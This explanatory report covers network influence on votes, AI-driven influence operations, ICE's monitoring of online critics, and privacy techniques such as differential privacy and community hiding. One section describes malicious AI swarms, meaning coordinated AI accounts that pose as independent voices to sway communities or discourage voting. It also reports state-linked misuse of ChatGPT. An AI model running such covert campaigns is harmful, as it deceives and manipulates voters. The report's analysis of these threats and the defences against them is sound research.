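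A small example shows why the arrangement of links matters. Six members of party A and six of party B each see how three other people intend to vote, and show their own intention to three. Members switch if at least two of the three people they see support the other party. If everyone sees two members of their own party and one of the other, nobody switches.

Now suppose someone rearranges the links so that three B members see two A members and one B member, while the other three see only fellow B members. The A members still see two of their own party and one B member. Everyone still sees three people and is seen by three. But the first three B members now switch to A, which leads by nine votes to three. Party B wastes much of its influence on people who already agree with it, just as a party wastes votes in an electoral district it wins by a landslide.

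Experiments with 2,520 people confirmed that such arrangements could tilt the vote, even though the parties were the same size and every player had the same number of connections. A few "zealots", players who never changed their intention, could have a similar effect if they were in the right places in the network. When both parties had gerrymandered networks, the group tended to deadlock. Stewart and colleagues also found lopsided patterns of influence in online discussions before US elections and in records of which legislators co-sponsored bills.

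This is direct evidence that links can change a collective decision, but the players were probably easier to sway than voters in an election. They had no real attachment to their parties and were rewarded for agreeing, whereas voters have convictions and other sources of information, and are not paid to avoid a deadlock. The lopsided patterns in real networks show that the conditions for the effect exist, but not that these patterns changed any result.

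### AI agents that join communities

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat that resembles the zealots. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. A swarm could map a social network, identify important communities and their beliefs, then join those communities and post messages adapted to their slang and concerns. If its accounts appeared in many communities at once, people might mistake them for independent voices and conclude that most people agreed with them. A swarm could also test which messages discouraged a particular group from voting.

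The argument combines separate evidence that algorithms can find communities, language models can write persuasively, and software agents can coordinate. The researchers say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms rank posts and whether they detect the accounts. The chatbot experiments measured the effect of one openly conducted argument. They did not test whether dozens of apparently independent accounts can change a community's opinion over several months by appearing to be a majority.

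As of October 2026, there was no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They expect people and AI systems to run campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and strategy while the software writes and translates content and maintains accounts. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the use of AI coincided with more articles and no detectable loss of credibility.

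They also explain how a swarm could affect people it didn't reach directly. Only an estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they included many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who influence everyone else. A radio host who mistook a swarm for public opinion could repeat its message to listeners who had never been online. But the swarm's influence is also limited, because its message can reach the offline majority only through people who may check or ignore it.

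Defending against a swarm requires much the same analysis as planning one. The 2025 paper recommends that platforms look for accounts whose activity is so coordinated that it is statistically unlikely to be independent, whatever they are saying, so that no one has to decide which opinions are true. But genuine grassroots campaigns also coordinate in bursts, and the researchers acknowledge that the two are difficult to tell apart. A swarm could also learn to imitate a grassroots campaign, which would make mistakes more likely. Facebook had a similar problem with movements of real people.

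### What the GoLaxy files contain

The closest thing to documentary evidence of such plans comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a state research institute. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, August 2025) reported on internal documents that Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson had found. The documents run to 399 pages, according to *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026). Benson and Goldstein write that the company used social media data to profile people and then engaged them through adaptable AI personas (*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, 2026).

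Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also described profiles of over 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people and maps of Taiwan's government institutions, including their political leanings and attitudes to China. A separate database listed Taiwanese politicians' job histories, homes and religions, according to Voice for Tibet's *Chinese database for spying on Taiwanese leaked*. A government could use such a file to pressure a politician even if AI personas failed to persuade anyone.

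What GoLaxy did with the profiles is less certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* summarises allegations that the company tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. The Salt Lake Tribune essay describes active operations only in the Indo-Pacific and treats their extension to the United States as a possibility. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Axios could not verify the documents at the time, but Goldstein and Benson have since published an archive of them in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

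The experts disagree about how far the technology has come. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), Benson says that the old limits of cost, scale and human labour "no longer apply". In *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), Ohlberg is more cautious, reporting that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing, and human operators remained central to the industry.

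Ohlberg also shows that GoLaxy is one of many Chinese companies selling tools to monitor and steer public opinion, mostly to domestic government bodies. It has sold a monitoring system since at least 2009. Like Cambridge Analytica, these companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate their abilities, so their product descriptions show what they want to sell more reliably than what works. More recent operations have not clearly done better. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that groups linked to China had used ChatGPT to write posts about US tariffs and AI policy, apparently with little impact, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026).

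### From a map to a vote

Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but researchers have sometimes measured voting itself. During the 2010 US congressional elections, Bond, Fariss and colleagues worked with Facebook on *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). Most users saw a reminder to vote that showed the faces of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Public voting records showed that turnout among these users was about 0.39 percentage points higher than among users who saw no reminder. A reminder without the faces had no such effect. The reminder with faces also raised turnout among the close friends of people who saw it.

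Friendships therefore did change whether people voted, though only slightly, and the message was the same for everyone. A platform could give such a message a partisan effect by using profiles to choose who receives it. Suppose it showed the reminder only to a million people who it predicted would support party A, and 80% of them did. If the reminder had the same effect, about 3,900 more people would vote, 3,120 for A and 780 for its opponents, a net gain of 2,340 votes for A. If the audience were evenly divided, the net gain would be zero. This calculation is hypothetical, and Bond and colleagues did not select users by party. Because this kind of targeting doesn't depend on wording, the weak results for tailored wording offer little reassurance.

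A hostile campaign may not reach the people it needs to. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large Twitter operation during the 2016 US election, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, according to the 2025 paper on swarms. The operation may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust. AI could make future operations cheaper and more adaptable.

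There is strong evidence that companies can obtain network data and that chatbots can shift opinions in paid surveys. Profiling works unevenly, and personal data adds little to a persuasive conversation. The way players are linked can change the outcome of a voting game, and a voting reminder that shows a user's friends can slightly raise turnout in a real election. No published experiment appears to have targeted a detected community with a covert campaign and then measured whether its members voted differently.

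## US immigration authorities' monitoring of online critics

A government can find a critic's home using the same kind of profile that political campaigns use to win people over. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, has paid contractors since 2020 to search social media for threats to its staff, and has also asked them to count criticism.

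On 1 December 2026, the Christian Science Monitor published *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, an investigation with the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. It drew on ICE's work statement of 28 May 2025, which set out what a contractor would have to do. An earlier version, an undated statement of objectives, is also public. These documents show what ICE wanted, which may differ from what its contractors delivered. Court filings and reports on individual cases show some of what happened in practice.

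### Contractors and responsible offices

The statement of objectives is nearly identical to a document from 2020, according to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025). The statement's list of platforms still includes StumbleUpon, which closed in 2018. The 2020 document led to a contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence company in Washington, so the monitoring began in Donald Trump's first term and continued throughout Joe Biden's.

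In a June 2025 notice titled *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring*, ICE gave small businesses a week to describe how they would do the work. On 22 September, two days after Barbaricum's contract ended, ICE hired Amivero, a Virginia company. The table compares the two contracts, using data from HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 70CMSW20C00000001* and YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026).

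| | Barbaricum | Amivero |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five and a half years | Up to three years |
| Maximum value | $6.03 million | $8.19 million |
| Maximum value per year | $1.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Bids | 3 | 16 |
| Full-time staff | 1.9 to 3.6 (2020 to 2023) | 15 on average |

At least four times as many people work under Amivero's contract, but the contract is a small part of ICE's surveillance budget. The agency's spending on surveillance technology and consultants rose by 57% to $258 million in the first full year of Trump's second term, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*. The Journal also reported that Amivero had subcontracted the work to Guidehouse, a large consulting firm.

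ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which normally investigates misconduct by the agency's own employees, is responsible for monitoring online critics. Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigation arm, also oversees social media monitoring (Maxwell, 2026, *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*).

A third office, which handles deportations, asked companies in October 2025 about a separate programme. Its draft work statement, ICE's *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), covers finding non-citizens whom ICE wants to remove. The office sought information including addresses, vehicles and associates, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025). The two programmes might use similar tools, but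 only OPR's is meant to protect ICE's staff.

### From a post to a dossier

In OPR's contract, "targets" are the people and places that ICE wants to protect, including at least 12 senior leaders. Each month, the contractor reports what strangers could find about these leaders online, such as home addresses and relatives' names, so that ICE can limit the exposure. This part of the work fits the agency's stated purpose and doesn't require monitoring critics.

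The rest of the monitoring starts with public posts. The May 2025 work statement lists Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. The Journal, citing a notice for the programme, counted nearly 20 sites, including Discord. Contractors do keyword monitoring, searching in real time for key terms and locations. YAC News reports that ICE's August 2025 privacy assessment also describes searches built on "threat-based keywords". The statement of objectives does not list the keywords, but the choice matters because a search for "kill" near an official's name would catch far fewer people than a search for "Nazi".

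ICE also asked for sentiment analysis, which sorts posts into positive, neutral and negative. Contractors had to report the number of "negative references to ICE" and the number of threats against leaders, employees and facilities. Under the May 2025 version, they would also track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. Software usually does sentiment analysis, but the statement of objectives does not specify whether software or people should assign the ratings, or how many errors ICE would accept.

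The next step is to decide who is dangerous. ICE wanted contractors to use "social and behavioral sciences" and psychological profiles to find people with a "proclivity for violence". The evidence could include pictures of weapons, but also "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Assessing this evidence requires human judgement or a model trained to imitate it, and ICE set no clear threshold, referring only to language that had "reached a level of concern".

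Once a contractor identifies a threat, it has 24 hours to produce a report on the author. The report should include, where available, the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history. ICE wanted contractors to match accounts across platforms, use facial recognition and find the person's specific location. Contractors must also explain how they identified the person, which could expose a mistake, but ICE did not say how certain they had to be of the identification.

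Some of ICE's requests to contractors seem unrealistic. The agency asked them to recover deleted messages and identify the websites people had visited before making a threat, but prohibited them from entering restricted accounts, interacting with users or impersonating anyone. Public posts do not contain a browsing history, so contractors could get one only from another source, if at all.

### What the papers say about relatives and associates

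ICE asked for "link analysis", with charts and graphs, to show whether a person might be associated with others who posed a threat. If a contractor could not fully identify someone, ICE also wanted it to name possible relatives and associates who might help ICE identify that person. According to the Journal, the programme's notice called for using public records, such as vehicle and police records, to map the "key relationships" of people flagged as the source of a threat.

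This is network analysis in a broad sense, though an investigator could do it by hand with a list of names. The statement of objectives does not mention community detection, a graph neural network or a score based on a person's contacts. It also does not specify who counts as an associate, whether contractors may look into the associates' own contacts, or whether they should monitor associates who have posted nothing about ICE. It includes follow-up monitoring of people with earlier "adverse findings" but no procedure for clearing someone.

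Homeland Security Investigations has looked for monitoring tools of its own. ICE (2023) released, under freedom of information law, a work statement for a platform that could analyse public data in many languages, including social media posts, in near real time. Clearer evidence of an interest in activists' contacts predates the current contract. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, ICE compiled dossiers on the activities and social circles of members of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' rights group in Vermont.

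### Threats and criticism

The agency justified the contract by saying that threats, many of them made online, had led to physical attacks on ICE facilities and employees' homes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, says death threats against officers have risen by 8,000% since Trump returned to office, but it did not provide the annual number behind this figure when asked. A rise from 1 threat to 81 and a rise from 100 to 8,100 are both increases of 8,000%, but they would justify very different programmes. According to a court declaration cited by the Journal, OPR investigated at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address) between January 2025 and March 2026. Some threats have led to convictions.

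Counting negative posts can also have an innocent purpose. If a contractor finds 30 threats in a week, ICE may want to know whether they came from 3,000 hostile posts or 300,000, since a rise in threats may only mean that more people are discussing the agency. That comparison requires only the total number of hostile posts, so tracking one user's emotions for a month does not help with it.

Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at DHS, told the Monitor that the arrangement "chills First Amendment-protected speech". She did not think threats against officers could justify collecting personal information wholesale. DHS denied conducting mass surveillance and said it uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties.

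Officially, contractors count critical posts but compile dossiers only on people who make threats. Whether this protects critics depends on what OPR treats as a threat.

### Subpoenas for anonymous accounts

If public information does not reveal who runs an account, DHS can demand the owner's details from the platform. It can issue an administrative subpoena without asking a judge first. A grand jury subpoena, by contrast, is part of a criminal investigation led by prosecutors. DHS has sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas to unmask online critics, according to people who spoke to the Journal. The number of incidents investigated may be lower, because a single case can require several subpoenas.

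In October 2025, a reader of a Washington Post article emailed an ICE lawyer who was trying to have an Afghan man deported, urging the lawyer to "err on the side of caution". Five hours later, Google notified the reader that DHS had subpoenaed his account information. About two weeks after that, two DHS agents and a police officer came to his home and questioned him about his opinions. DHS withdrew the subpoena after he challenged it in court. Morris, Steinbaugh and colleagues (2026) describe the case in a *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* they filed on behalf of another critic.

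DHS also withdrew its demands for information on 11 Reddit accounts after Reddit objected that the First Amendment protected the users' posts. The Journal identified ten people who had fought subpoenas. DHS had dropped three of these cases, three were pending, and judges had upheld grand jury subpoenas in the other four. None of those four subpoenas had led to charges by August 2026.

A withdrawal protects the person who complained but prevents a judge from ruling on the practice. A newer lawsuit might produce such a ruling. According to The Swarm's petition page *Tell Congress*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleges that officials used at least 35 grand jury subpoenas in "Investigation 18" to expose critics of ICE. Officials reportedly used some of the subpoenas to request credit card or bank account details.

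### A warning over an email

David Streever, a writer in Rochester, New York, emailed ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, on 26 January 2026. Federal agents had shot dead two people observing immigration operations in Minneapolis that month. Streever compared Lyons to the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich and predicted that Lyons's conscience would torment him for the rest of his life. He did not threaten violence, and he used his own name.

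Five months later, two ICE agents went to Streever's home. He was abroad, so they left his wife a notice saying that he might have broken federal law and asking him to "discontinue" his behaviour and sign the form. Two days later, another agent looked for him at a hotel in New York City. His wife had not told the agents where he would be staying, and the complaint does not explain how they found out.

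Streever's case is evidence of how low OPR's threshold could be once it had a name and a critical message. It does not show that the monitoring contractors found him, because he had written directly to Lyons.

A second case did involve social media. The agents who visited Streever's home gave a similar notice the same day to Paigelynne Gonyea, who was working at a polling station in Syracuse. It concerned an Instagram post that identified the agent who shot one of the people in Minneapolis. DHS later said she had published his home address, which she denies. Maxwell reports she had not been charged.

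DHS called publishing an officer's address "a FEDERAL CRIME", but the law quoted in its own notice applies only to people who publish restricted information in order to threaten, intimidate or incite violence, or who know that someone will use it for such a purpose.

Streever sued on 6 July. DHS defended the notices in court, but its filings showed that it had closed its investigation of him at the end of June without telling him, according to OPB's *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (2026).

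On 15 September, Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a limited preliminary injunction that bars the government, while the case continues, from acting on its threat to prosecute Streever or making similar threats against him. The government did not dispute that the First Amendment protected his email, so the main question was whether its response had been coercive. Contreras found that it probably had been, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home*. He noted that the government had sent agents to Streever's home with a written warning rather than asking him "kindly" to tone down his language. He also refused to dismiss the case. DHS responded to the ruling but did not say whether it would appeal.

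The order concerns threats of prosecution. It does not decide whether ICE may monitor public posts, count criticism or map people's relationships.

### Who would be drawn in through links

A score based on associations would extend the programme to people who have said nothing about ICE. Suppose contractors flag 50 accounts, 10 that have made real threats and 40 that have only been rude. If each account has 200 contacts, with no overlap, adding those contacts brings in 10,000 people. Of these, 8,000 are connected only to a flagged account that made no threat.

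In practice, many contacts would overlap, so the list would be shorter, but people who know several flagged users would get higher scores. Some might be conspirators, but others would be relatives, a lawyer who represents several protesters, a local reporter, or the organiser of a church group that helps immigrants. The score cannot distinguish between them. It would also reproduce any mistakes in the original flags, which are likely to be numerous because real threats are rare among angry posts.

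If the list included non-citizens, another part of the same agency could deport some of them, although the papers do not show that OPR passes associates' names to the deportation office.

US law recognises that exposing a group's members can deter people from joining. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, partly because members whose names became known had faced threats and lost their jobs. A government that maps public follows, replies and group memberships may be able to reconstruct much of such a list without asking the organisation for it.

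### Evidence on chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Streever's complaint says he has held back some remarks on social media, even to friends, in case someone misinterprets them. This is one person's account, and his lawsuit depends partly on showing harm.

Research suggests that he is not unusual. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism dropped in June 2013, when journalists revealed the extent of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The timing supports a connection, but interest in the topics could also have fallen for other reasons, and the study measured reading rather than speech.

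*Under Surveillance* (2016), an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, dealt more directly with political speech. She reminded some participants that the government monitors online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about US airstrikes. Even among people who thought the surveillance was justified, those who believed that most others disagreed with them became less willing to speak. However, Stoycheff measured what people said they would do, and a general reminder is milder than a visit from federal agents.

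No published study appears to have measured the effect of ICE's programme on posts about the agency. Some people may respond to a warning by speaking more. Gonyea, for example, gave her notice to journalists. ICE's own reports would be poor evidence of this effect, because a fall in negative references could mean either that people think better of the agency or that they are afraid to criticise it.

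### Requests that AI developers have reported

Other governments have sought similar tools. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in Western countries. It appeared to run on other companies' models, so the bans would not have disabled it.

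In October 2025, OpenAI described another user who had asked for help planning a "probe" to search several platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The user said it was for a government client. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against critics, including people living abroad.

Both ICE and these users wanted to turn public posts into regular reports for the authorities. OpenAI saw what the users typed into its product, but often could not confirm who employed them or whether their systems worked. By contrast, ICE's requirements, contractors and payments are on record, and people it has targeted can sue. But ICE's statement of objectives does not name the models that contractors should use, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether an AI developer's rules would apply.

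### Checks on the programme

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess the privacy risks of systems that collect identifiable information. ICE approved its assessment in August 2025, a month before hiring Amivero. The assessment disclosed that people whose posts ICE collects receive no direct notice, and that they can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who can see their posts. Restricting an account offers limited protection when friends' accounts remain public. An assessment can inform the public, but it does not give people a way to opt out or require an outside body to approve the programme. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring* criticises DHS notices for giving only "the vaguest outlines" of what the department does.

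The Privacy Act of 1974 prohibits agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, but makes an exception for records relevant to authorised law enforcement. The exception clearly covers a file on someone who threatened to shoot an officer, but ICE would find it much harder to justify a month-long record of a critic's emotions unless it could show that the record was relevant to investigating a threat.

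Outsiders know about the programme mainly from public procurement records, which allowed The Intercept to report on it seven months before ICE chose a contractor. But the records contain little about what contractors do once hired, or even who does the work. Barbaricum's contract listed no subcontractors, although HigherGov found invoices showing that another company had worked on it. ICE can audit its contractors, but the contractors' reports are "Law Enforcement Sensitive", and their employees must sign nondisclosure agreements.

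Platforms can also resist this monitoring. In 2016, the ACLU of Northern California revealed that Geofeedia, a company selling social media monitoring to police, had access to data from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The platforms cut off its access, and Facebook and Instagram later explicitly banned developers from using their data for surveillance. These rules are most effective against companies that collect data through a platform's official channels and are harder to enforce against contractors who read public pages, especially since ICE requires that searches never reveal its involvement.

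Subpoenas give platforms more power because the government needs their cooperation. Reddit's objections protected 11 users, and Google's notice gave the man who had emailed the ICE lawyer a chance to go to court. Users lose that chance if a company complies without telling them. The government may also put pressure on platforms, as it did with Facebook over the Chicago group that shared sightings of immigration agents.

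Courts have provided the strongest protection so far, but usually only after the government has acted against someone. People who only suspect that ICE has recorded their posts may not be able to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to an Army programme that collected information on civilian political activity, holding that a chilling effect from the programme's mere existence was not enough to bring a case. Someone named in a chart of associates may never learn about it, and so may never have the evidence to challenge it.

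ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) investigates misconduct by the agency's employees, so a complaint to ICE that its agents had abused the monitoring programme could be investigated by the same office that runs the programme.

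## Technical protection: private graph analysis and community hiding

Courts usually step in only after officials have acted against someone, but researchers have developed technical protections that could prevent some of the exposure. One is differential privacy, in which whoever holds the network data adds random noise to what they publish. Another is community hiding, in which members change their own links so that an algorithm no longer groups them together.

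### Protecting a link or a person

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a published result. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Private Algorithm for Community Detection*, define it for two networks, G₁ and G₂, that differ by a single link. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any set X of possible results,

Pr[A(G₁) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G₂) ∈ X] + δ

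A smaller privacy budget, ε (epsilon), gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so a result can be at most about 11% more likely with the link than without it. The other term, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where this limit fails, and it is zero in the strictest version.

This definition, called edge privacy, protects one link, while node privacy protects a person together with all their links. *Node-Private Community Detection in Stochastic Block Models* (Klopp and Zadik, 2026) defines node privacy by comparing networks that differ in any or all of one person's links. If Anna has 200 friends, edge privacy hides whether Ben is one of them, but a published result could still show that she belongs to a certain group. Under node privacy, every result must be almost as likely as it would be if all 200 of her friendships were different.

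Node privacy requires much more noise, because the noise has to cover the largest change one record could make. *SoK* (2022), a survey of differential privacy for graphs, gives the example of counting triangles, or sets of three people who are all linked to each other. In a network of 1,000 people, a newcomer who befriended everyone could add up to 499,500 triangles. If nobody could have more than 20 friends, one person could affect at most 190 triangles.

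### Flipping links at random

The simplest way to publish a whole network with edge privacy is to take each pair of users and, with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), reverse whether they are linked. A real link then appears in the published network with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and a false one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The first probability is e^ε times the second, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

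The table shows the expected result for 1,000 users with 10,000 links among them. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so 489,500 pairs are not linked.

| ε | Chance of flipping a pair | True links left | False links added | Share of published links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 7,300 | 131,600 | 5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8,800 | 58,300 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9,900 | 3,300 | 75% |

Before publication, an observer who knew only the number of links would have given any two users a 2% chance of being friends. Seeing a link between them in the published graph raises this to 13% if ε is 2 and to 75% if ε is 5. An observer who already put the chance at 50% would become 88% sure if ε is 2 and 99% sure if ε is 5.

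The number of false links grows with the square of the number of users. On a platform with a million users who have 20 friends each, an ε of 2 would produce about 60 billion false links alongside 8.8 million real ones, a graph too large for most analysts to store.

Flipping also hides friendships better than it hides groups. Suppose the 1,000 users belong to two political camps of 500, and Anna has 18 friends in her own camp and two in the other. If ε is 2, the published network would show her with, on average, about 73 links to her own camp and 61 to the other. An observer who knew everyone else's camp and assigned Anna to the one with more links would be right about 88% of the time, even though most of her published links are false.

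### Adding less noise

A platform can be far more accurate if it keeps the network to itself and publishes only a result. For example, to publish the total of 10,000 links with an ε of 1, it can add random noise that changes the total by less than three about 95% of the time. However, members have to trust the platform with the real data. The alternative is local privacy, in which members randomise their own links before sending them. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of methods for publishing private graphs, that this usually makes the results much less accurate.

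Cohen-Addad and colleagues still flip links, but far fewer of them. Their algorithm uses only the number of links between a user and a large set of other people, so a few random changes within that set are enough to hide whether any particular link exists. The number of false links therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of users instead of its square. The slightly altered network must stay secret because the guarantee covers only the communities that the algorithm finds.

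The tests used artificial networks with two equal-sized communities, where each user was linked to about 10% of their own community and 7% of the other. The privacy budget was 0.5, at which ordinary flipping reverses 38% of all pairs. The table shows the share of users each method placed in the right community. Guessing would place 50% correctly.

| Users | New method | Ordinary flipping, then a fast algorithm | Ordinary flipping, then spectral clustering |
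|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 63.6% | 98.6% |
| 20,000 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 100% | no result | no result |

Spectral clustering, which finds groups from the main patterns in the whole table of links, did best on the smaller networks despite the heavy noise. But it took about 46 minutes for 20,000 users, compared with five for the new method. The new method's privacy guarantee was slightly weaker because, unlike the other two, it allowed a small δ.

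These networks were unusually favourable, because they had only two communities to find and, at 20,000 users, about 1,700 links per user. D'Silva and colleagues tested eight edge-private methods on four real social networks, the sparsest of which had about seven links per user. They ran the Louvain method on the original and published networks and compared the groups it found. For most methods the agreement was close to zero, or no better than chance, at every privacy budget from 0.5 to 20. These methods also had a harder task, because they publish a whole network for any use, while Cohen-Addad and colleagues' algorithm only finds communities.

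Node privacy is further from practical use. Klopp and Zadik prove that any strictly node-private method has at least a 1/(1 + e^(2ε)) probability of failing to recover everyone's community, which is about 12% if ε is 1. Reducing that risk to one in a million would require an ε of at least 6.9, which lets one person's links make a result about 1,000 times more likely. Klopp and Zadik treat this risk as a drawback of privacy, but the uncertainty protects members who don't want to be classified. One node-private method that D'Silva and colleagues examined would have to delete practically everyone from a network of 200 people, even with an ε of 100.

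### Private graph neural networks

Message passing makes private training harder. After two rounds, Anna's record affects the friends of her friends, and the noise has to cover all of these effects. *Convergent Privacy Framework for Multi-layer GNNs through Contractive Message Passing* (2025) addresses this with message passing in which each round shrinks the difference one record can make, so less noise is needed for the same level of privacy.

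Researchers disagree about which parts of a model they can usefully make private. According to the survey *Graph Learning* (2025), one team proved that publishing private representations of individual nodes cannot provide both strong privacy and acceptable accuracy. Another team proposed "decoupled" graph convolutions, which protect the trained model and its predictions instead. The team found that these balanced privacy and accuracy better than earlier private models on seven node classification benchmarks.

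A private model may also have unprotected parts. D'Silva and colleagues found that the deep learning methods they surveyed added privacy only to the later layers, because one person's influence on the message-passing layers is hard to isolate.

Edge privacy can also be combined with other defences. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) addresses attackers who try to infer the structure of a training network from the finished model. It combines its own defence with four edge-private methods and reports little loss of accuracy at privacy budgets of 1, 5 and 9. At 9, however, e^ε is over 8,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak and any real protection has to come from something else.

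### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one record, but it allows results that describe the population. Suppose a platform trains a model with strict node privacy on members who have disclosed their politics. The model can still learn that friends have, say, a 70% chance of supporting the same party (homophily), because this pattern hardly depends on any one person. Anyone with the model could infer Lena's undisclosed politics from those of her ten friends. The model would make almost the same prediction if her data had never been used in training, so the guarantee holds even though the prediction exposes her.

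Koskela and Seif (2025), in *On the Price of Differential Privacy for Spectral Clustering*, consider edge privacy better suited to community detection than node privacy, because relationships define a community. That makes sense if the secret is a friendship, but hiding each friendship does little to protect someone's religion when the algorithm correctly publishes which religious community the person belongs to.

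The protection also weakens when links depend on one another. If an algorithm protects one link with a budget of ε, its guarantee for k links weakens to kε. With an ε of 0.5, any one of Lena's ten friendships can make a result at most 1.6 times more likely, but all ten together can make it up to 148 times more likely. Friendships tend to form in clusters. When one link connects two separate groups, others usually follow, so hiding the first link doesn't remove the evidence that it exists.

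D'Silva and colleagues tried to recover links from the published versions of a Facebook network with 4,039 users. They correctly predicted whether two people were linked about 60% of the time, whether the privacy budget ε was 1, 3 or 9. A separate attack that tried to rebuild the network reduced the error from about 140% to 79% for most methods. The researchers blame the assumption that links are independent. The 60% accuracy does not prove that any method violated its privacy guarantee, since an ε of 1 allows an observer who starts with even odds on a link to be right up to 73% of the time. But if the link predictions had depended on individual links, a larger ε should have made them more accurate. Their unchanged accuracy suggests that they relied on broad patterns in the network, which the noise left intact.

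The privacy guarantee covers only information released through the private algorithm. A platform that publishes statistics this way still holds the original links and any shadow profiles of people who never joined. A contractor who reads public posts for ICE does not need the statistics. In federated moderation, added noise could limit what a coordinator learns from each server's updates, but not what the server's own operators see.

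### Hiding a whole group

Community hiding is meant for people who cannot rely on whoever holds the data. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) asked whether people could evade network analysis by managing their own connections. They wanted to help the public and oppressed activists protect themselves, and to help security agencies understand how terrorists escape detection. In *From Community Detection to Community Deception*, Fionda and Pirrò (2016) give the example of activists trying to avoid Laplace's Demon, a protest monitoring system developed by a pro-Kremlin group.

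Waniek and colleagues measure how well a group is hidden with a score between 0 and 1:

μ = α × (k − 1) / ((c − 1) × s) + (1 − α) × h

Here c is the number of communities the algorithm finds (at least two), k is the number that contain members of the hidden group, and s is the largest number of members in any one community. h is the share of outsiders who are in a community with at least one member. The analyst chooses α, which sets the weight given to scattering the members relative to surrounding them with outsiders.

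For example, a group of four belongs to a network of 20 people, and an algorithm finds four communities in the network. It puts two members of the group in one community and one member in each of two others. These three communities also contain 12 of the 16 outsiders. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 2/(3 × 2) + 0.5 × 12/16, or about 0.54. If the algorithm had put all four members in one community with no outsiders, the score would be 0.

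This score does not consider whether the members can still reach one another, but Fionda and Pirrò's deception score does. In their example from the karate club network, the Louvain method had found a community of six, so the community's deception score was 0. One set of changes raised the score to 0.307 but cut one member off from the other five. Another raised it to 0.436 and kept all six connected. A protest group that hid itself in the first way might no longer be able to pass a message to all its members.

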